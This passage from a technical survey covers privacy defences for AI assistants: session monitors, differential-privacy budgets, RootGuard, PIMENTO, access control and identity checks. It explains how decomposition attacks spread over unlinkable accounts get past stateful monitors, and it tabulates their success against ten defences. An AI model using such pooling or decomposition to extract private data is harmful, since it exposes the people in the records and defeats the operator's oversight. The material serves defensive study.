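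In other tests, the harmful turns are too obvious to show whether scoring the whole conversation helps. *HRGuard* (2026) compares alarms based on single turns with alarms based on an accumulated score, using a guard against manipulation in relationships. The results were essentially identical because the attackers' single turns already scored well above the threshold. *TRACE* (2026) raises the concern that existing defences for longer conversations mostly recognise attacks that resemble their training data. TurnGate's drop in performance on unfamiliar subjects supports this.

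Apart from CAMP's four conversations and Mishra and colleagues' conversations about collecting personal facts, the detection rates here come mainly from tests of misuse and may not carry over to personal data. A conversation about a dangerous procedure becomes harmful when the user has the missing steps, and a model with enough technical knowledge may recognise when that happens. With personal data, when the conversation becomes harmful depends on how many people fit the description and what the user can look up elsewhere, neither of which can be determined from the transcript.

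*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the set of harmful aims as unknowable in advance, so an operator can't give the monitor a complete list. An operator also can't list every private fact in advance, such as John's worries about his heart.

### How often an alarm is right

Most benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. In a real service, harmful ones are probably rare, so a monitor with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms.

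Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

Only about 1 in 100 of the monitor's alarms is correct, even though the monitor is better than any that Shen and colleagues tested. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless conversations.

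With TurnGate's rates, only about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be right. That figure is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because Shen and colleagues deliberately made their harmless conversations resemble the harmful ones. But it shows why a detection rate is of little use without a false-alarm rate measured on conversations like the service's own.

Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. If it replaces a few names before sending a message to an outside model, most users won't notice. If it closes accounts, it will punish about 105 innocent users for each guilty one it catches, assuming each conversation comes from a different person. Staff could check the alarms first, but at five minutes each this would take about 840 hours, nearly all of it spent reading innocent users' private conversations.

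The 12-person firm would have far fewer alarms to check. If its managers had 500 conversations with the assistant each month, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms a month. But whoever checked them would see what managers had asked about their colleagues, along with any answers about salaries and medical leave.

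## Privacy budgets and noise added once

A session monitor only estimates risk, so someone who asks enough questions may get past it. An operator can limit what any sequence of answers can reveal by adding random noise to each answer and keeping a running total of the possible leakage. Differential privacy provides the rules for this accounting. These rules suit an assistant that reports figures from confidential records, but they are much harder to apply to prose.

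### What one noisy answer can reveal

Differential privacy limits how much a system's output can depend on any one person. Take two datasets, x and y, that differ only in one person's data. As Dwork and colleagues define it, a system is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible output,

P(output from x) ≤ e^ε × P(same output from y)

With ε = 0, the system's output could not depend on the data at all. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.105. Dwork and colleagues suggest thinking of ε as a small number, no larger than 1.

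Before releasing a count, an operator usually adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. The average size of the noise is 1/ε. The table shows the effect at the 12-person firm, for a manager who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the newest employee has taken medical leave.

| ε | Average error of the count (people) | Highest certainty the manager can reach (%) |
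|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.3 |

At ε = 0.1 the newest employee is very well protected, but an average error of ten people makes a count of 12 staff meaningless. The same error would hardly affect a hospital's count of 100,000 patients.

These limits hold whatever else the manager knows. Suppose the manager has already found out which of the 11 longer-serving staff took leave. Subtracting their total from an exact count would reveal whether the remaining person did too. The noisy count still protects that person, because the definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that agree about everybody else. Any later calculation on the noisy count, including combining it with facts from elsewhere, is post-processing and can't weaken the guarantee. An auditor that allows exact answers has no such guarantee and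 fails when somebody learns a salary from another source.

The guarantee doesn't cover conclusions that a reader could have drawn without the person's data. It is also weaker for facts that several people share. If five colleagues caught the same flu, an answer with ε = 0.1 protects them as a group only at ε = 0.5.

### Adding up the cost of many answers

If each of k answers satisfies ε-differential privacy, all of them together satisfy kε-differential privacy. This result, called basic composition, holds even if users choose each question after seeing the previous answers. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 therefore have a combined ε of at most 10, which would allow the manager to become 99.995% certain.

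Advanced composition, which Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, gives a smaller total in exchange for a small probability δ′ that the limit fails:

total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second is 1.05, so the total is about 5.9, compared with 10 from adding the ε values. The total is lower because each noisy answer shifts a reader's belief about a person slightly, sometimes towards the truth and sometimes away from it. These shifts partly cancel, so their typical sum grows with the square root of k. The second term covers the slight average drift towards the truth.

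Cancellation helps only when there are many answers. For ten answers at ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.6, while simple addition gives 1.0, so an operator would use addition.

A total of 5.9 is still a weak guarantee because it would let a manager become more than 99% certain. To keep the total for 100 answers at 1, the operator would have to set ε for each answer to 0.01 under basic composition or about 0.02 under advanced composition. Counts would then be off by an average of 100 people in the first case and about 50 in the second.

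Large datasets can support far more questions than this. Dwork and colleagues analyse a variant of differential privacy that uses noise from a normal distribution. By their formula, a hospital with 10,000 patients could answer 2,000 counting questions by adding noise to each answer with a standard deviation of 100 patients, or 1% of the total. Someone who had narrowed one patient's record down to two equally likely versions would pick the right one at most 59% of the time, even with all 2,000 answers. The noise needed depends on the number of questions, not the number of patients, so the firm would also need a standard deviation of 100 to answer 2,000 questions with the same protection.

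Dwork and colleagues also show that an operator needs about this much noise anyway to prevent reconstruction and related attacks. Diffix also added noise to every answer, but with a standard deviation of only four over thousands of questions.

### Stopping in time and reporting the total

The advanced composition formula assumes that the operator fixes the number of answers and the ε of each one in advance. But an assistant's users may ask for a rough figure first and then, depending on the result, request a more accurate one, which requires a larger ε. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for this situation.

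A privacy filter stops answering before the total privacy loss exceeds a budget that the operator set at the start. Suppose the budget is 1 and a manager has used 0.2 on a rough count of sick leave and 0.5 on an average salary. The filter would refuse a question that needs 0.4 but allow one that needs 0.3. Unlike a per-response filter, it bases its decision on a record of what the system has already released.

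A privacy odometer measures the total privacy loss from the answers given so far. It doesn't require a budget, so someone else must decide when to stop answering.

With simple addition, users can choose each ε as they go without loosening the bound on total privacy loss, as *DDUO* (2021) notes. The tighter bounds from advanced composition are harder to keep, because someone watching the answers arrive could continue until the answers happened to reveal an unusual amount and then stop. The 2016 filters allowed for this, but according to *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022), their bounds contained constants too large for practical use. The later paper constructs filters that essentially match the advanced formula, so operators can have both flexibility and a tight total. An odometer is harder to build because its reading must be valid at every moment, including one that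 the user picks because the reading looks favourable. For this reason, the 2016 odometer's bounds were sometimes slightly worse than those of the ordinary theorems.

When a filter simply adds up the privacy losses from its answers, users can compute the total themselves, so its refusals, like those of a simulatable auditor, reveal nothing about the records.

However, harmless questions, such as how many staff cycle to work, use up a privacy budget as fast as dangerous ones do. A limit on maximal leakage has the same drawback.

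### The 2020 census

Abowd and colleagues tested the differentially private system that the US Census Bureau adopted for 2020 by running it on the 2010 data and repeating their reconstruction attack. Among the people most exposed in 2010, the share of correct inferences about race and ethnicity fell from 95% to 22%, close to the 20% from random guessing.

The table shows the percentage of records rebuilt by the attack that matched the Bureau's confidential records on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

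| Residents in the block | 2010 method | 2020 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 74.0 | 8.0 |
| 10–49 | 93.0 | 18.2 |
| 50–99 | 93.1 | 27.3 |
| 100–249 | 92.2 | 38.5 |
| 250–499 | 91.4 | 52.6 |
| 500–999 | 90.8 | 63.7 |
| 1,000 or more | 91.7 | 76.0 |

The noise changes the figures most for the smallest blocks, where people are easiest to single out. A reader can therefore learn little about the six residents of a block from its published figures. People who need accurate figures for small places lose the most under the new system.

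Critics concentrated on redistricting, the redrawing of voting districts. In 2021 Christopher Kenny and colleagues analysed a trial version of the protected data. They argued that its noise made it impossible to draw districts with accurately equal populations, and that it was biased against some areas depending on their racial and political make-up. Abowd and colleagues reject these conclusions and cite two other studies that found the protected data good enough for redistricting. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because a district combines many blocks and much of the noise cancels when their counts are added.

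The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the results of the attack suggest. For the redistricting data, the Bureau set ε at 19.61, which by definition means that one person's data could change the probability of an output by a factor of more than 300 million. The evidence that the system protects people at this setting comes mainly from testing it against one attack, and a better attack might do more harm.

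The Bureau first produced a protected file of individual records and then computed the tables from that file, rather than adding separate noise to each table. When Abowd and colleagues reconstructed records from the tables, they recovered this file almost exactly, but were no more successful at identifying people than if the Bureau had given them the file.

### Answering from a protected copy

A smaller operator can do the same by adding noise to the data once, deleting or locking away the original, and answering every question from the noisy copy. The answers are all post-processing, so they use no privacy budget beyond the ε of the copy, and nobody has to count them.

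At the firm, the operator could make a copy of the medical leave records in which each employee's answer is randomized once, with a 73% probability of recording the true answer and the opposite answer recorded otherwise. This satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1. Someone who started from even odds about an employee could be at most 73% sure after seeing the entire copy, and the same limit would apply if they subtracted one count from another to isolate the newest employee.

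A single answer from the copy is less accurate than a fresh noisy count at the same ε. Corrected for the expected number of false entries, a count of all 12 staff from the copy would have a standard deviation of 3.3 people, compared with 1.4 for the fresh count. But if the operator had to divide that ε among three fresh counts, each would have a standard deviation of 4.2. The copy is therefore more accurate when there are three or more questions, and the operator can use it to answer questions about all 4,095 possible groups.

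Adding noise to the data once, before answering any queries, is one of the few arrangements in which a filter without memory doesn't undermine the overall privacy guarantee. The filter can let through every answer, to any number of users, because the noise already protects the data.

As Dwork and colleagues point out, the reconstruction theorem means no noisy copy can be accurate for every possible question. An operator has to decide in advance which figures matter most and make the copy accurate for those. New data also needs new noise. If the firm adds a protected record of sick leave every year, the yearly privacy losses add up for anyone who stays at the firm.

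### RootGuard

Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. Their system, RootGuard, protects a user whose agent sends medical measurements to an outside service. The service may be dishonest, or somebody may later steal or subpoena its logs.

Take a liver-disease score called FIB-4, which the service calculates from a patient's age, platelet count and two enzyme levels, AST and ALT:

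FIB-4 = age × AST / (platelets × √ALT)

RootGuard treats the four measurements as roots, meaning the values from which everything else follows. It then works in four steps:

1. Before the conversation starts, it divides a total privacy budget among the roots. If the agent knows the formula, a root gets a larger share, and so less noise, when it affects the score more.
2. It adds noise to each root once and stores the results. It encrypts names and other identifiers instead, in a way that keeps their format.
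3. When the service asks for a root, the agent sends the stored value, however often the service asks.
4. When the service asks for something that depends on the roots, the agent calculates it from the stored values and adds no further noise.

If one of the declared values depends on others, as body mass index depends on height and weight, RootGuard calculates it from their noisy versions in the same way.

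The usual alternative adds fresh noise to every value that leaves the agent, so a service can average repeated answers to cancel the noise. It can also learn more by asking for a value calculated from the private one. Suppose x lies between 1 and 100 and the service asks for 1/x. Raising x from 1 to 2 moves it across about 1% of its range but moves 1/x from 1 to 0.5, across about half of its range. Noise that looks large enough for x may therefore hide very little when the agent adds it to 1/x. Anshumaan and colleagues calculate that this can make nearby values of x up to 100 times easier to distinguish.

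The tests of RootGuard covered eight medical formulas with two to four inputs each, using measurements from 200 men per formula in a US health survey. The table gives the average error in the final score, as a percentage of the score's typical size, at ε = 0.1. The rows differ in how many times the service requested each value before the final calculation.

| Earlier requests per value | Fresh noise | Noise once, equal shares | RootGuard |
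|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 20.3 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 8.7 | 5.6 |

In the middle row, RootGuard's error is 7.8%, compared with 20.3%. The improvement comes partly from adding noise once and partly from giving more of the budget to the measurements that matter.

However, the level of privacy protection differs between rows. With fresh noise, each release uses a privacy budget of 0.1. RootGuard adds up the budgets that all these releases would have used and applies the total to the roots at the start, so each root gets less noise than a single fresh release would. The total is larger in the lower rows, so RootGuard adds less noise and becomes more accurate. Anshumaan and colleagues present the extra requests as an advantage for RootGuard's accuracy, but a user who wanted the protection of the first row would have to accept its error of 13.6%.

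In a second test, an attacker who knew how the system worked tried to estimate one measurement. With fresh noise, the attacker's error fell from 16.5% after one request to 5.9% after 16. (The paper's list of contributions gives 21.8% and 6.2%, but its results and conclusion give these lower figures.) With RootGuard, the error stayed at 15.1% however often the attacker asked. The attacker had chosen the measurement to which RootGuard adds the least noise, so fresh noise protected it slightly better against a single request, but RootGuard protected it better by the fourth.

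Anshumaan and colleagues also had a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, run the user's side of 21,600 sessions by calling RootGuard or one of the alternatives as a tool. At the middle row's settings, the errors were 7.6% for RootGuard and 22.2% for fresh noise, close to those in the simulation. The service could read every reply the model produced.

RootGuard's ε = 0.1 gives much weaker protection than the same figure in the census or the hospital because RootGuard uses metric differential privacy, in which protection weakens as two values get further apart. RootGuard divides each measurement's range into 1,000 steps. The probability of an output can differ by a factor of up to 2.7 between two readings ten steps apart, and by a factor of up to about 22,000 between readings 100 steps apart. The service may therefore be unable to tell a normal reading from a slightly different one but still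 be able to recognize an extreme one.

That is deliberate, because the service has to assess the patient. On a scale where 0% means the noise never changes a patient's risk category, RootGuard scored 7.0% and fresh noise 15.7%. The service therefore still learns most patients' correct risk category, which may be more sensitive than the exact enzyme levels.

Anshumaan and colleagues also assume that software finds every sensitive value in what the user writes. Any value it missed would be sent unprotected, and a remark that only implies a diagnosis contains no number for RootGuard to add noise to. They tested numerical measurements from one user in one session and left free text to later work.

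### What a budget could mean for prose

Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) explain in *PIMENTO* why differential privacy is difficult to apply to free text. It requires a clear idea of one person's contribution to the data. That contribution may be a row in a database, but in a folder of doctors' notes, information about one patient may be spread over many documents, hidden in paraphrases or implied by other facts.

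Earlier methods therefore protected single words, or the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. Sadia and colleagues object that protecting a word is not the same as protecting a person, and that the noise can destroy the meaning of the text. According to work they cite, some methods produce coherent text only at settings too weak to protect anyone. Anshumaan and colleagues restricted one text method to numbers, tried it on their medical measurements, and got average errors of 263% to 403%. Its privacy setting, ε, isn't directly comparable with that of their own method, but changing it hardly affected the error, so a weaker guarantee would not have made the method useful.

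PIMENTO avoids the problem by turning the text into a database first. A hospital researcher might ask how many patients reported worse symptoms after starting a new HIV drug. Existing software extracts patients, drugs and symptoms from the notes into tables. A language model translates the question into a database query, and PIMENTO adds noise to the resulting count.

The amount of noise depends on how the model writes the query. To count patients who got a certain drug from a cardiologist, the model could use a table that links each cardiologist to hundreds of prescriptions, or one that links each visit to a few medication orders. Both queries give the same count, but one changed record could affect hundreds of matches in the first query, so its count needs far more noise.

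PIMENTO has to look at the data to find the better query, and this also uses some of the privacy budget. It therefore creates an artificial copy of the database with ε = 1.6 and tests possible queries on that copy, which uses no more of the budget. Each answer from the real data then uses another 1.0, so by simple addition ten answers use 11.6 in total. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, PIMENTO found a correct query with the least possible noise for 75.3% of questions, compared with 49.1% for the same model without the search.

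PIMENTO's differential privacy guarantee protects one row of a private table. If the table has a row for each visit, a patient with ten visits gets only a tenth of the stated protection. When PIMENTO uses differential privacy, it answers only counting questions, so it can estimate how many patients got worse but can't summarise their notes. The query was also wrong for 18% of the test questions, and the researcher can't tell from the noisy result that it answers a different question.

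An assistant that looks up documents before it replies faces a similar limit. Differential privacy requires that no one person's documents change the reply by much. One possible design gives several copies of a model different documents, lets them vote on each word and adds noise to the vote, much as Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani did with privately trained models. Voting preserves information that many documents share, such as a drug's usual side effects, but loses a detail that appears in only one patient's file, so this type of private retrieval is unsuitable for looking up that file.

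### Keeping data out of the model's reach

The simplest limit is to give the assistant no access to the sensitive data. If it can't read the medical leave column, no sequence of questions can extract that column, and the operator doesn't need to add noise or count questions. People could still infer some medical leave from other data, such as a rota that shows who needed cover.

An instruction to the model doesn't achieve this. Sadia and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a set of documents and a privacy policy to follow, and it still revealed prohibited information in 18% to 52% of its responses, depending on the test set. PIMENTO instead has a model translate the policy in advance into rules that the database applies. This reduced the rate to between 0% and 2.1%, and all the remaining leaks came from mistakes in translating the policy.

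The rules can also account for some harmful combinations. If a policy hides patients' HIV status but allows access to their diagnoses, PIMENTO can detect that a diagnosis reveals the status and hide the diagnosis too. It can detect only connections that appear in the description of the database.

In *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) enforce access rules while the model writes a query. The operator marks each column as public, hidden, usable only in conditions or usable only in aggregates such as averages. Whenever the model is about to name a column, the software removes forbidden columns from the model's options, so it can't write a query that breaks the rules. On all three open models they tested, 0% of queries broke the rules. On one benchmark, direct prompting broke them in 1.7% to 41% of cases.

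This guarantee covers one query at a time. If the firm marked salary as usable only in aggregates, the assistant would still give the two averages that together reveal the newest employee's pay. A column usable only in conditions can be even less safe. If medical leave were marked this way, a query could still list everyone who took it, because the output would contain only names.

Hiding a column limits the total leakage from it, but restricting how queries use a column doesn't. However, once a column is hidden, nobody can use the assistant for tasks that require its data. Access control also cannot protect facts that are already public.

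### Who chooses ε, and what happens when the budget runs out

No theorem determines the right value of ε. A larger value makes answers more accurate and gives the people in the records less protection, so choosing ε means deciding whose interests matter more. At the Census Bureau, a committee approved the final settings for the main 2020 population tables. At the firm, the employer would probably choose ε, though its managers would benefit from the accuracy and its staff would bear the risk. An operator can also advertise a low ε while protecting single rows instead of people, or nearby values instead of all values, as PIMENTO and RootGuard show.

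When the budget runs out, the strict response is to answer no new questions about the data. The assistant can still repeat earlier answers and calculate new figures from them, since this uses no more of the budget. But a manager who asks a new question in November may not get an answer because colleagues used up the budget in March.

Renewing the budget every month doesn't undo what earlier answers revealed. With a monthly budget of 1, simple addition gives a total of 12 after a year for records that don't change, so the figure of 1 no longer describes anyone's protection. An operator who expects questions to continue indefinitely would do better to make a protected copy of the data at the start. The operator also has to decide whether all users share one budget, because users can pool their answers.

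### Questions about one named person

Noise works for statistics because a count of thousands of people hardly depends on any one of them, but an answer about one person depends almost entirely on that person. Suppose a manager asks an assistant whether Ann took medical leave, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. With a privacy budget of ε = 0.1, the reply can be right at most 52.5% of the time, which is little better than a guess. With ε = 5, it can be right 99.3% of the time. Any ε large enough to make the reply useful to the manager also exposes Ann's private information.

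Numerical facts allow some compromise between privacy and usefulness. A salary accurate to within £3,000 may be good enough for planning a budget, just as RootGuard's noisy measurements are good enough for many diagnoses. But it may also let a colleague work out whether Ann earns more than Ben. Names, diagnoses and yes-or-no facts often have no nearby value that is both useful and safe.

For questions of this kind, the operator has to decide who may know the answer. PIMENTO can give a doctor exact figures for the doctor's own patients and a noisy count for the rest of the hospital. The firm could likewise let the manager who arranges cover see exactly when Ann will be away, while everyone else gets noisy totals. Telling the manager this doesn't weaken the noisy totals' protection of Ann's colleagues, because differential privacy holds even against a reader who knows everything about Ann.

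## What happens when requests cannot be linked to one person

Every stateful defence keeps a record for some unit, such as one account, one company or all users of the service. The defence works only if that unit covers all the responses that reach the same reader. Brown and colleagues, whose monitor stores each user's most suspicious requests, assume that the defender can track a user through a stable account or identifier. Many services can't be sure of this, because one person may hold several accounts and two people may share their answers.

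### Linkable groups and pooled responses

A linkable group is the set of requests that a service can tell come from the same user, for example because they share an account. Aggregation depends on a different set, the requests whose responses reach one reader or several readers who share them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, call the people behind such a set an access coalition. (Bowen Sun also led the work on TwinGate, the monitor that compares each request with everyone's earlier ones.)

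Grouping requests by account can separate people who share answers or combine people who don't. Two managers with separate accounts are treated as two users, even if they tell each other what they learned. A company may also send all its customers' questions to an outside model through one account, which makes hundreds of strangers look like one user.

Suppose one manager at the 12-person firm asks how many staff took medical leave last year, and another asks the same about those who joined before this year. The assistant answers "7 of 12" to the first and "6 of 11" to the second. The managers learn whether the newest employee took leave only if they share their answers and subtract. Whether or not they do, the assistant receives the same questions from the same accounts in the same order, and it gives the same answers.

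Sun and colleagues prove that no rule based on visible traffic can distinguish two such worlds. The rule's input for the first request is identical in both worlds, so its decision is the same. (If the rule uses chance, the proof uses the same coin flips in both.) The input for the second request is therefore identical too, and the same reasoning applies to every later request. Refusing every request would prevent the harm, but the operator still couldn't find out which world it was in.

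An output filter has the same limitation. The model drafts the same responses whether or not somebody is going to pool them, so the filter's input is the same in both cases. So is anything else the service computes from the traffic, including summaries, similarity scores and the model's internal activations. A filter therefore can't withhold just the harmless responses that somebody will pool.

The proof doesn't cover information from outside the traffic, such as an identity document or evidence of what the recipient did with a response. Most of the possible remedies rely on such information.

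### The price of refusing without knowing

An operator can still refuse some requests without knowing whether anyone is pooling the answers. Suppose that over a year honest managers ask for the 12-person figure 20 times and the 11-person figure five times, and none gets both. People who will combine the two figures also ask for each one once.

Refusing either figure would prevent the harm, so the operator should refuse the one requested less often. But the operator can't tell which of the six requests for that figure is the dangerous one, so to be certain of stopping it, the operator has to refuse all six, including the five legitimate ones. If the operator instead refuses all six with a probability of 20%, it refuses one legitimate request on average, and the combination still succeeds 80% of the time.

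Sun and colleagues prove a general version. If an attacker gets one attempt at each piece of a harmful combination, the lowest achievable success rate for the attacker is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the average number of honest requests that the defence blocks and D is the number it has to block for full protection. At the firm D is 5, and a B of 1 gives 0.8. When there are several harmful combinations, D adds up the honest requests for the rarest piece of each one, and the formula gives the success rate for the combination that the defence protects least.

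This limit applies even to a defender who remembers every request, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each response would contribute. It assumes that nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from honest requests for the same piece, and that the combinations share no pieces. If they did share pieces, one refusal could block several combinations, and the defender would need fewer refusals.

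The defence that reaches the limit makes a single random choice at the start. With probability B/D, it refuses everyone the rarest piece of every combination. Otherwise, it answers every request. An operator is unlikely to want such a defence, but no other rule does better by this measure.

To quantify this, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that two commercial models refuse to do outright. Each task needs several pieces that are acceptable by themselves, with 365 pieces across all tasks. They also generated 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces, about 31 per piece. Adding up the honest requests for each task's rarest piece gives D = 1,998, an average of 22 per task.

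1,998 / 11,393 = 17.5%

Full protection therefore blocks 17.5% of honest requests. If the operator accepts at most 1% false refusals, B is about 114, and the formula gives the attacker a success rate of at least 94.3%. An operator willing to protect only some tasks can start with those whose rarest piece few honest people want. Protecting a quarter of the tasks this way blocks 2.2% of honest requests.

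These percentages are shares of the honest requests for the same pieces, which may be a small part of a service's traffic. If those requests made up 1% of all honest requests, blocking 17.5% of them would affect fewer than one honest request in 500. The operator might accept that, but the people blocked would all have a legitimate need for those particular answers.

When a service refuses to reveal personal data, the number of honest users it turns away depends on how many want the same fact. Many managers have a use for the average salary of all 12 staff, so refusing to give that figure would turn many of them away. Few people ask a public chatbot about a particular private person, so a service could refuse all such questions and affect only a small number of users, though these would include old friends trying to get in touch and journalists checking a name. The service would also have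 to recognise that the person is private.

### Ten policies on the same requests

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies on these tasks. One applied no defence, and another used information that no real service has: exactly which piece each request would supply. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of the honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded one of these limits.

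The table shows six of the ten, along with an ideal defender who knows which responses are combined and blocks only the request that would complete a task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Honest requests for the same pieces blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 |
| Model judging a summary of related requests | 97.6 | 0.6 |
| Model comparing requests with a list of protected tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 |
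| Shared record of pieces released, recognised by similarity | 93.9 | 1.4 |
| Shared record of pieces released, recognised perfectly | 0 | 22.3 |
| Ideal defender who knows who pools | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show how much it helps to know who pools responses. Both defenders know what every request contributes and stop every attack, but the one who doesn't know where the responses go has to refuse more than a fifth of honest requests to do so. Keeping a separate record for each linkable group eliminated false refusals, but attacks spread over unlinkable accounts then succeeded every time.

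The shared record blocked 22.4%, more than the theoretical 17.5%, partly because it had to decide on each request before later ones arrived. On the same set of requests, a planner with hindsight could have protected every task by blocking 17.1%.

TwinGate did far worse in this test than in its developers' earlier ones, probably because the honest users here wanted exactly the same pieces as the attacker. Settings that kept TwinGate within the 1% limit for those users blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

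The monitors that relied on a language model all used a small one, with two billion parameters. A stronger model would probably recognise dangerous pieces more reliably, but the main problem was telling the attacker apart from honest users who wanted the same thing. Five of the eight scoring methods separated relevant requests from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.97 or higher. Sun and colleagues also tried 1,381 combinations of monitor and threshold on tasks that played no part in building the defences. In the median case, the attacker's requests were only 1.03 times as likely to be refused as matching honest ones.

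A monitor can still look effective if nobody counts how often it refuses these honest users. On the same unfamiliar tasks, the model that judged summaries cut the attacker's success rate to 2.5%, but it refused 64.7% of the honest requests for the same pieces.

The percentages don't describe any real service, because the tasks are synthetic and a model wrote the honest requests. Sun and colleagues point out that public collections of conversations don't show who shares answers with whom. The proof that identical traffic can hide pooling doesn't depend on the synthetic data.

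### When grouping does help

The 17.5% figure assumes that honest requests come from accounts with no recognisable history. If honest users keep returning under the same accounts, the assistant can use their history to help judge whether a request is honest. If the firm's payroll clerk has asked for the total of the 11 longer-serving staff every month for years, the assistant could answer the clerk and refuse anyone who asks for that total for the first time.

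Sun and colleagues examined an extreme case in which all honest requests for a piece come from one stable group and the attacker's request comes from a new one. In this case, refusing the first request from each unfamiliar group, for one piece per task, stops every attack. It also blocks one honest request per task, or about 0.8% of the total instead of 17.5%.

Real services probably fall between these extremes. In hundreds of randomly generated groupings with a 1% limit on false refusals, the attacker's median success rate was 80%, and most rates were between 36% and 91%. The rule also treats every new manager as a suspect, a problem that an average doesn't show. It offers no protection if the payroll clerk passes the figure on.

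When attackers can make repeated attempts, even this advantage disappears, and the success rate approaches 100% at any fixed low rate of false refusals.

### One budget each, or one for everybody

Privacy budgets have the same problem. Suppose the firm gives each manager a budget of ε = 1. A manager who starts from even odds can then become at most 73% sure whether the newest employee took medical leave. If three managers pool their answers, their combined ε can be as high as 3, which would let them become up to 95% sure. Five managers could become up to 99% sure.

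At the firm, the number of managers at least caps the total budget. On a public service with free accounts, one determined person can keep opening new accounts, so a budget of 1 per account doesn't limit what that person can learn.

The operator could plan for pooling by making each account's budget smaller. To keep the total for 1,000 accounts at 1, the operator could give each account only 0.001. An account that used its whole budget on a single count would get an answer that was off by 1,000 people on average, which would make most of a hospital's figures useless.

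A shared budget counts every answer against one total, no matter who asked, so its guarantee holds even if people use many accounts or share their answers. However, some users can exhaust the budget for everyone else. If the firm's total is 1 and each answer uses 0.1, the whole company gets ten new answers. On a public service, someone could deliberately use up the total to shut others out.

Giving each user a fixed share of the total budget is fairer. The firm could allow five managers 0.2 each, for example. Where accounts are free, one person can still open several and take more than their fair share, but the total leakage stays within the budget. Separate budgets would put privacy at risk, because each new account would increase the total leakage allowed.

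An operator answering requests for figures from a fixed dataset can avoid both problems without linking accounts by adding noise to a copy of the dataset once and answering every request from that copy. This doesn't help with assistants that write prose about named people, so their operators have looked for ways to tie accounts to people.

### Identity checks, fees and control over outputs

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks some users for a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. Users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, Anthropic hasn't said what share of users will have to verify their identity.

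An identity check could let a service discover that two accounts belong to one person. It is unclear whether Anthropic's check does this, since the company says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is. No identity check can reveal that two different people are sharing answers. For example, the firm's assistant can identify every manager by name, but it has no way to detect whether the two who asked about medical leave talked to each other.

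Fees or waiting periods for new accounts make it harder to get many of them. That may be enough to deter someone to whom the secret is worth little. A curious colleague probably won't pay £20 for a second account, but a private investigator with a client might. A fee therefore deters some people but doesn't limit what those who pay it can learn, and it excludes honest users who can't afford it.

Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which in principle let people prove that they are entitled to one account without revealing who they are. These would be a better basis for personal budgets than stored passport photos, though friends could still pool their answers.

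Vetted access gives the riskiest capabilities only to people the operator has checked. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme of this kind for security researchers, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how the company later added tiers for people who could show they worked in cyber defence. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1 individual members have also had to log in with a passkey that relies on a physical device. Members who don't do so revert to standard access.

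A passkey makes an account harder to steal or lend, so requests from that account are more likely to come from one person. Vetting also gives users something to lose, which secure research centres rely on when they admit named and trained researchers to confidential records. This approach suits a service with a few thousand specialist users much better than a chatbot that anyone can open.

Finally, the operator can control how people use outputs. Sun and colleagues list narrower permissions, restricted tools, sandboxes and controlled release as ways to do this. The firm's assistant could read Ann's leave dates, arrange cover for her and tell the manager only that the shifts are filled. This is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with pooling between friends, because people can't share responses they never received. But it works only for tasks that software can finish by itself,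 and a manager deciding whether to hire somebody needs to know the figures.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep in 2026

Monitoring across requests requires a record of them, which many business customers' contracts forbid. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no copy of a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious risks of misuse may become visible only across several interactions.

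Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts and outputs for its most capable models be kept for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests, so its systems have to analyse the requests together. The rule also applies on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the affected models, which have included Claude Fable 5.2 since November.

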